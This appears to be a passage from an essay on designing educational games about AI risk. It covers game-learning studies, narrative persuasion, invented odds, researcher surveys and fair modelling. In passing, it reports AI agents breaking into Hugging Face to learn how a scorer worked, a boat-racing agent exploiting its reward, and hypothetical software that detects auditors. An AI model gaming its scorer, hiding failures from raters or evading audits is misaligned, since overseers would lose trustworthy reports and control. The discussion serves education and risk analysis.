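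Bad News is a choice-based game in which players pick from a short list of ready-made options. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the News* that this demands little thought, gives people little reason to play again, and may leave them with too simple an idea of how misinformation works. In their own game, one player is an influencer who promotes an untested remedy during an epidemic, and the other is a journalist who tries to correct the claims. Both write their own messages, and a language model plays five citizens who decide whom to trust.

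The 47 players got better at telling real headlines from fake ones, with their average score rising from 11.5 to 12.5 out of 20. A separate group of 50 people, who spent about an hour reading examples of misinformation, didn't improve significantly. But the readers became more confident, while the players' confidence stayed about the same, which is another reason to distrust self-ratings.

The comparison doesn't show that writing messages works better than picking from a list, because nobody played a choice-based version. The players also had guides to spotting and correcting misinformation, while the readers had only examples. Even the advantage over reading is uncertain, because Tang and colleagues recruited the two groups separately and tested each group's improvement without directly comparing the two groups.

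Free writing also has drawbacks. Reading the news, their opponent's messages and five citizens' reactions in every round left some players exhausted by the end. The game rewards persuasion, which isn't always the same as accuracy. One citizen was so attached to traditional medicine that evidence alone often failed, and players had to tailor their arguments to her. A language model could give players of an AI safety game more freedom too, but the designer would have to check that it didn't reward persuasive plans that would be useless in practice.

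### Why a good story can mislead

Stories can change what people believe about the real world, even when people know the stories are made up. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) explain this by "transportation", or absorption in a story. Absorbed readers are picturing the events and caring about the characters, so they have less attention left for arguing against the story's claims.

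Participants read a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to those the story implied, for example about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. In an experiment with 69 people, the more absorbed readers also noticed fewer passages that didn't ring true. Whether people were told the story was fact or fiction generally made no difference.

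People who already agreed with a story might find it more absorbing, which would explain the link between absorption and belief without any persuasion. In another experiment with 258 people, Green and Brock gave some of them instructions that made it harder to get absorbed, and those readers' beliefs moved less towards the story. Noticing false notes is only an indirect measure of arguing back, since a reader can overlook a clumsy sentence and still disagree with the whole plot.

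An invented story about one violent psychiatric patient is almost no evidence of how dangerous such patients are. Absorption still made the story more persuasive, and would presumably have done the same for a story about a harmless patient. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) found that people who read false claims about the world in a piece of fiction were more influenced by them two weeks later than just after reading. They may have remembered the claims but forgotten where they came from.

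A moving game about AI can therefore teach a mistake as effectively as the truth. A player who grows fond of the technician in *The City's Mind* could end up believing that real AIs wake up and start to question their orders, and better writing makes this more likely. These experiments used ordinary stories without choices, and adding choices might weaken or strengthen the effect. Having to decide gives players a reason to stop and think, but they may also become more attached to a course of action they have chosen.

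### What to do with one hour

A discussion after play lets people disagree. Wouters and colleagues found an average advantage of 0.20 for games on their own and 0.41 for games combined with other teaching. They suggest that players often learn to apply an idea without being able to explain it, and that putting it into words helps them remember it and use it elsewhere. But the extra teaching may have helped on its own. *Teacher-Mediated Digital Game-Based Learning and Children’s Emotional Intelligence in Inclusive Classrooms* has the same problem with programmes that combine a game with mentoring, because nobody can tell which part helped.

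The evidence for debriefing itself comes mostly from training. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 people and found that those who held a debrief performed about 0.67 standard deviations better than those who didn't. This is a large effect, but it is for task performance. Explaining why an AI might pursue the wrong goal is a different skill, though talking about mistakes may well help with that too.

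A teacher with one hour should therefore spend less than half of it on the game. Pupils could first spend five minutes writing down why an AI might cause harm even though its makers meant well. A question like this tells people what to look for, which is a problem in a trial but useful in a classroom.

Pupils could then play for 20 minutes, in pairs at one screen, agreeing on each choice. In the studies that Wouters and colleagues combined, people who played together, usually in twos, had an average advantage of 0.66, compared with 0.22 for people who played alone. Pupils should be able to learn the game's rules in a couple of minutes. If no suitable game is available, the teacher can print ten pairs of bridge reports, let each pair of pupils choose which report to reward, and reveal the real quality at the end.

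The next 25 minutes should be for discussion, starting with what happened. Pupils who rewarded the confident reports can explain what they liked about them, and the class can look for the missing sensors. The teacher could then ask which rule produced the result and what would happen if it were different. The teacher should also explain that approval was a poor guide in the bridge exercise because the reports were written to make it so, and that it is often a good guide in real life.

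The class should also spend some of this time on what the game left out. The teacher might say that informed people disagree about whether such mistakes could lead to catastrophe, and ask pupils for the best reason to doubt it. If the game had a story, the teacher can also ask then which parts really happened. A pupil frightened by the ending may need to hear that its author chose it.

In the last ten minutes, each pupil could write about an unfamiliar case, such as the bus company that rewards its AI for punctuality at the last stop. Pupils should work alone, because a confident partner can hide that somebody hasn't understood. If the teacher has another ten minutes, a second case a few weeks later would be better than a longer first lesson. The benefits of several sessions and the results of repeated testing with Bad News both suggest this, although neither study was about AI.

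### What may not carry over

This advice should suit AI risk reasonably well, since pairs, discussion and revision are useful in most subjects. But the effect may not be the same size. Wouters and colleagues found an average advantage of 0.66 for games that taught languages and only 0.11 for biology, a result that could be due to chance. They also had only two comparisons involving adults over 25, whom many makers of AI safety games most want to reach.

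In most of these studies, the researchers also had right answers to test against. A headline in a misinformation test is either real or fake, and a course on research ethics has rules that students can get wrong. World Climate uses a model of how emissions warm the planet, and scientists can check that model against past temperatures. When the designer of a game about AI labs sets the risk of disaster at 10%, there is no such record to check, so players who remember the number have learned only what the designer assumed.

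Some of what such a game teaches can still be right or wrong. A pupil can misdescribe how companies train chatbots, what Bostrom's orthogonality thesis claims, or why a recent incident happened. If a pupil writes that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because they wanted power, the teacher can point to the investigators' finding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. But a claim that agents like these will seize power one day is a forecast, so the teacher can only ask for the pupil's reasons.

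## Where does simplification distort the arguments?

A game's designer has to choose an ending, even for a forecast that a teacher could leave open. The designer must also decide how many turns the game lasts, who the player is, which options appear and whether the AI can speak. Designers often make these choices to keep the game short, cheap to make or exciting, but the choices also change the argument, and players may mistake a convenient rule for a research finding.

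### Odds the designer picked

If every turn of a game carries a 5% risk of disaster, the chance of disaster over 20 turns is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). At 1% per turn, it is 18%. Most players would accept either per-turn risk as reasonable, although disaster is the usual ending at 5% and fairly rare at 1%.

| Risk per turn | 10 turns | 20 turns | 40 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
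| 5% | 40% | 64% | 87% |

If each turn carries a fixed risk of catastrophe, a designer who doubles the number of turns because playtesters wanted a longer game also makes AI look more dangerous. It's safer to choose the total risk first, then calculate the risk per turn. For a total risk of 10% over 20 turns, the risk per turn should be about 0.5%.

This calculation assumes that each turn brings a new danger, as when a lab releases a new model every turn. If the story is about one system that is either safe or flawed from the start, a 5% chance that it is flawed is still 5% after 20 turns, so the computer should randomly decide once, at the beginning, whether the system is flawed.

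Survive99, a browser simulation of life after AGI arrives, uses its failure rate as advertising. In *I Built a Survival Sim for AGI Collapse*, its maker, who claims to be a builder and not an AI researcher, describes five scenarios, including a job takeover and a policy vote. The maker says that 80% of players fail the job category and nobody passes all five, and calls Survive99 a "stress test" for "the 1% survival odds".

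The 80% may be accurate, but it measures how hard the test is, since any examiner can fail 80% of a class by raising the pass mark. The maker doesn't say how many people have played or where the 1% comes from. If players had an independent 80% chance of failing each category, only one in 3,125 would pass all five (0.2⁵), so perhaps nobody has done it because only a few hundred people have tried.

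The maker defends the harsh scenario by arguing that people won't act until they feel the risk. This is a decent reason for making a scenario harsh, just as it is reasonable to hold fire drills more often than fires occur. But the share of players who lose shouldn't be presented as an estimate of the real risk. On the last screen, a designer could show that share beside the risk the designer believes in, with a sentence on where each number comes from.

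### What winning implies

A player who wins *The Choice Before Us* has found a solution in the game, and may assume that a real-world solution is also known. If a game can't be won, the player may conclude that nothing would help.

Researchers' opinions don't support either conclusion. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published new results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that 1,489 researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Of these, 51% put it at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers in an earlier survey ranged from 0% to 100%.

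These figures need some care because only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies. The replies date from December 2024 and are guesses about something that has never happened. Still, a designer can't cite the figures to support a game in which everyone dies or one in which everything turns out fine.

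A designer who thinks catastrophe is likely can still make a winnable game without contradiction, because a risk estimate is about what people will do, not everything they could do. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, but he also thinks the companies could stop on their own. However, a winnable game also suggests that people already know which decisions would be enough to prevent catastrophe, which is doubtful.

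A designer could instead let good play lower the risk without removing it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. They thought practical safeguards would make the harm less severe, but that each risk would still have more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. They counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, a much lower bar than extinction. When the computer reruns a careful player's choices at the end, most runs could go well and a few could still end in disaster.

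LessWrong users discussed a more ambitious answer while considering a branching game based on Yudkowsky's list of "lethalities", his reasons for expecting attempts to align a superintelligence to fail. In the obvious version, every choice would lead to failure, so one user suggested ending every menu with "I have an idea not listed here". The player would write a plan, and a chain of moderators would try to refute it. A refuted but interesting plan would become a new branch. The player would win if the plan got past every moderator and convinced Yudkowsky that it might work.

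Another user objected that the moderators would take too long and that players would dread defending their ideas. They preferred a hidden option for players who had explored many branches. It would let players say that they don't know what to do but want to keep trying, then lead to an appeal to support alignment research.

The first version is honest, since it claims no solution but leaves room for one. However, Yudkowsky would be the final judge, and other researchers might accept a plan that he rejects. Judging would be fairer with a panel that included someone who expects ordinary engineering to solve the problem. The hidden option would take much less work, but a player who thought the author had closed a branch too quickly would have nowhere to say so.

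### One player and many deciders

In a single-player game, the person who reads the warning usually has the power to act on it. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) describes a case in which the engineers who gave the warning lacked that power. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in its booster rockets, argued for hours that the cold made a launch too dangerous. Their managers agreed and recommended a delay, but overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected. The shuttle exploded, killing all seven crew members. In a choice-based version, the player would read the engineers' warning, choose to delay the launch and save the crew.

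AI involves even more people. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* held developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for addressing the risks. Price adds that NASA at least had a procedure for hearing its engineers, but the institutions that would do this for AI don't exist yet.

The risk that someone releases a dangerous model also grows with the number of labs able to do so. If five labs each have a 90% chance of refusing and decide independently, there is a 41% chance that at least one releases a model (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). A player who runs the only lab in the game and is just as careful faces a 10% risk, and may conclude that the world needs one sensible person in charge.

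Putting one person in charge does have advantages, though. Players can trace outcomes back to their own choices, which is hard when five other parties are acting too. And if Irving is right that companies could stop without waiting for their rivals, "everybody decides" can become an excuse. A simple compromise is to let the player decide but let others overrule them. In the safety-testing game, the player could refuse the sales director's sixth request and then read that the board approved the release anyway. They could then replay the same week as a board member to see why.

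### What the menu leaves out

Designers of a game about running an AI lab have a practical reason not to let the player refuse to build powerful AI, because refusing would leave the player with nothing to do. But some people think refusing is the right choice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that avoiding extinction requires stopping the race, with coordination among "all relevant companies and governments". A player who refuses to build could spend the rest of the game trying to negotiate such an agreement and finding out whether anyone is cheating.

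A game's choice menus can also leave out the other side of the argument. AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. If the only fast option in a game belongs to a greedy executive, about a third of these researchers would have no option that represents their view.

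Doubting the premise is the hardest option to write. A game in which the AI always turns out to be dangerous makes every doubter look foolish by the end, however good their reasons were. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) makes it easier to write a better doubter because it divides the argument into steps: some AI systems will be capable enough to threaten humanity, some of those will have the wrong goals, some of those will seek power, and humans will permanently lose control as a result.

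Hadshar found the evidence "concerning but inconclusive", and its strength varied between steps. The evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals was strong. OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets, and the boat went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, instead of finishing the race. Examples of systems learning the wrong goal from correct feedback, like the robot that follows red doors, were few and open to interpretation. Hadshar found no public examples of misaligned AI systems seeking power.

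That was in 2023, and a doubter in a story set today would need newer arguments. After the attack on Hugging Face, they could hardly claim that AI agents never break into other people's computers. They could still point out that the agents were after a score rather than lasting power. The game should let players agree with the doubter, and in some playthroughs those players should turn out to be right.

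### A villain with a voice

Designers have good reason to give the AI a voice, since players need somebody to argue with and real chatbots talk. But once ASHWOOD or the city's AI has a personality, players may think the danger begins when a machine becomes angry or conscious.

Sceptics sometimes make the same assumption. An article in Flux says there is no obvious path from today's models to an AI that can "form a hostile intent" or evade every attempt to contain it. The argument for catastrophic risk depends on the AI evading those attempts, but not on hostile intent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who thought a more probable danger was an AI that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing something else. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports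 that researchers who study such scenarios worry that people will unintentionally lose control as they hand over more tasks to AI.

In one version of this worry, no single AI is to blame. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also quotes *Gradual Disempowerment*, which warns that the danger may come from many parts of society affecting one another as each moves away from human control. An author could write an unusual game about this, in which no character threatens anyone. On each of 20 turns, the player lets software take over one more job at the town hall, and the town saves money. On the last turn, the player tries to reverse a housing decision and finds that nobody who works there knows how the software made it.

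The malice in a game's story can also come from people. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers, most of whom saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society. A story about a dictator with an obedient AI would therefore be reasonable, but it would teach players about misuse rather than misalignment.

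Game writers who want to keep the AI's humanlike voice can check whether the plot would stay the same if the AI felt nothing. If it would, a character can explain that the AI's actions don't depend on feelings, perhaps an engineer who reads out its friendly messages and then the goal it was pursuing. If the plot depends on resentment or a longing for freedom, the game does not illustrate the usual argument for AI risk.

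### Evidence that never happened

When Yudkowsky tried to explain advanced AI, people often brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that they treated films like history. They didn't think the events had happened on Earth, but they would ask whether building a very smart AI hadn't "led to" nuclear war, as if it had on some other planet. Yudkowsky once made the same mistake. When somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character didn't exist.

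His main objection is that a story must follow one path. An author can't give the hero a weapon that has a 30% chance of being a titanium sword and a 20% chance of being an iron crowbar, or leave the outcome at "I don't know". Stories also influence which questions people ask. Somebody who starts from *The Terminator* wonders who would win a war between humans and robots, and may never wonder what other kinds of AI people could build.

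Games are somewhat better placed than films here, because a designer can program in the probabilities and generate a different world for each playthrough. But someone who plays once still sees only one world, and it may feel more like real experience than a film does because the player made the decisions.

Thought experiments such as Bostrom's paperclip maximizer and Parfit's man who doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays are invented too. They work because they test an inference. One coherent counterexample refutes the claim that every intelligent being must reject a pointless goal, and readers can check whether it is coherent by thinking about it, without knowing how often such cases occur. In the same way, the bridge reports show that approval can rise while quality falls, but not how often this happens when companies train chatbots.

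A game can support a claim that something is possible, or that one thing doesn't guarantee another, but a claim that something is likely needs evidence from outside the game. A teacher can ask pupils to restate the game's argument without mentioning its characters. "The raters couldn't see the sensor failures, so the training rewarded hiding them" still works as an argument, while "The AI betrayed the technician, so AIs will betray us" depends on the characters.

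Even a philosophical dialogue can distort an argument when one person writes all the parts. A reader of one of Yudkowsky's fictional dialogues accused him of generalising from fictional evidence, because the story made its refutations look stronger than they were. Whoever writes a choice-based game also writes the sceptic's lines, so the game can mislead in the same way.

### Harms that are already here

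Some critics object to the choice of subject. In 2023, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the "wonderful stories" in popular books about superintelligence, but pointed out that a danger that is easy to tell a story about isn't necessarily the greatest one. That is a fair warning to game designers, who need a plot. The Flux article adds that it costs AI companies much less to talk about a hypothetical threat than to deal with present harms.

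AI researchers worry about much more than extinction. Portfolio reports that in the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same about powerful AI with badly set goals.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of catastrophe makes people care less about harms such as bias and misinformation. Across three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently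 reduce concern about immediate harms, which people still rated as more likely than catastrophe.

In the second experiment, though, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Reading a few headlines is also very different from playing a game for an hour, and the experiments measured concern rather than time or money. If a class uses its only lesson on AI for a game about extinction, it has no time left for biased hiring software, even if the students are still concerned about it.

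Price asks why people shouldn't care about both, since governments have to regulate both. He also argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. *Nature*'s editors therefore needed very strong grounds for setting the risk aside, and he doesn't think they had them.

This is a good argument for making games about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't justify exaggerating that risk. A player who discovers that the designer invented the odds may reasonably distrust the rest of the game. One game can also cover present and future harms while staying on one subject. A designer could begin with biased hiring software, as *Echoes of Algorithm* does, then ask what would change if the software could also detect when someone was auditing it.

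### How to tell a fair model from propaganda

A campaigner's game can argue for one side and still be honest, as an essay can. *The McDonald's Videogame* is openly hostile to its subject, and players can easily identify the rules they might dispute. One-sided games become a problem when players can't find out what the designer assumed or see what would happen if those assumptions were wrong.

The designer can begin by publishing the game's assumptions on a page players can read afterwards, including the risk per turn, how much a rival's success is worth and how the AI got its goal. Players should be able to adjust some of these. For example, a game could let them set the three chances that Omar multiplied: that the AI has a wrong goal, that it hides the goal and that nobody can stop it. A worried player might choose 80%, 70% and 60%, which gives a 34% risk of catastrophe. A sceptic might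 choose 20%, 10% and 10%, which gives 0.2%. Both could play the same game and see which estimates they disagree on.

Adjustable settings don't make a model neutral. Many players will never change them, so the starting values matter a great deal. A survey can supply some of these values, but the designer should include the survey question too, because the answer can depend on its wording. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the typical answer was 2042, but when it asked when every occupation could be automated, the typical answer was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys may also include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field. The settings can also leave out some concerns, so a player who expects trouble from the town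 hall's software rather than from a deceptive AI will have no way to adjust for it.

A fair game also needs a route on which the sceptic is right and caution does harm. In some playthroughs, the AI could be safe, and the technician who shut it down would learn that the shutdown delayed a useful medicine by two years. If caution never does harm, the designer has left out the main reason people hesitate to choose it. It would help to have a sceptic write that route, or at least read it and say whether they recognise their own view.

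Lantz is more relaxed about the distance between a game and its subject. In Y Combinator's *Frank Lantz* (2018), a podcast interview, he compares games to a painting of a horse, which nobody wants to have to feed. He thinks the gap between a simulation and the real thing lets people reflect on it. He wanted players of *Universal Paperclips* to become absorbed in the game, then step back and wonder what else in their lives was like it. When the interviewer asked whether the average player does this, Lantz conceded that he might be "painting a picture of something that's not really happening".

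Players can only reflect on a simplification they notice. They can tell without help that paperclips are a joke, but they won't see a 5% risk per turn unless the designer shows it to them. The best time to show it is probably just after the ending, when players have stopped trying to win and might be curious to change the 5% to 1% and rerun the same decisions.
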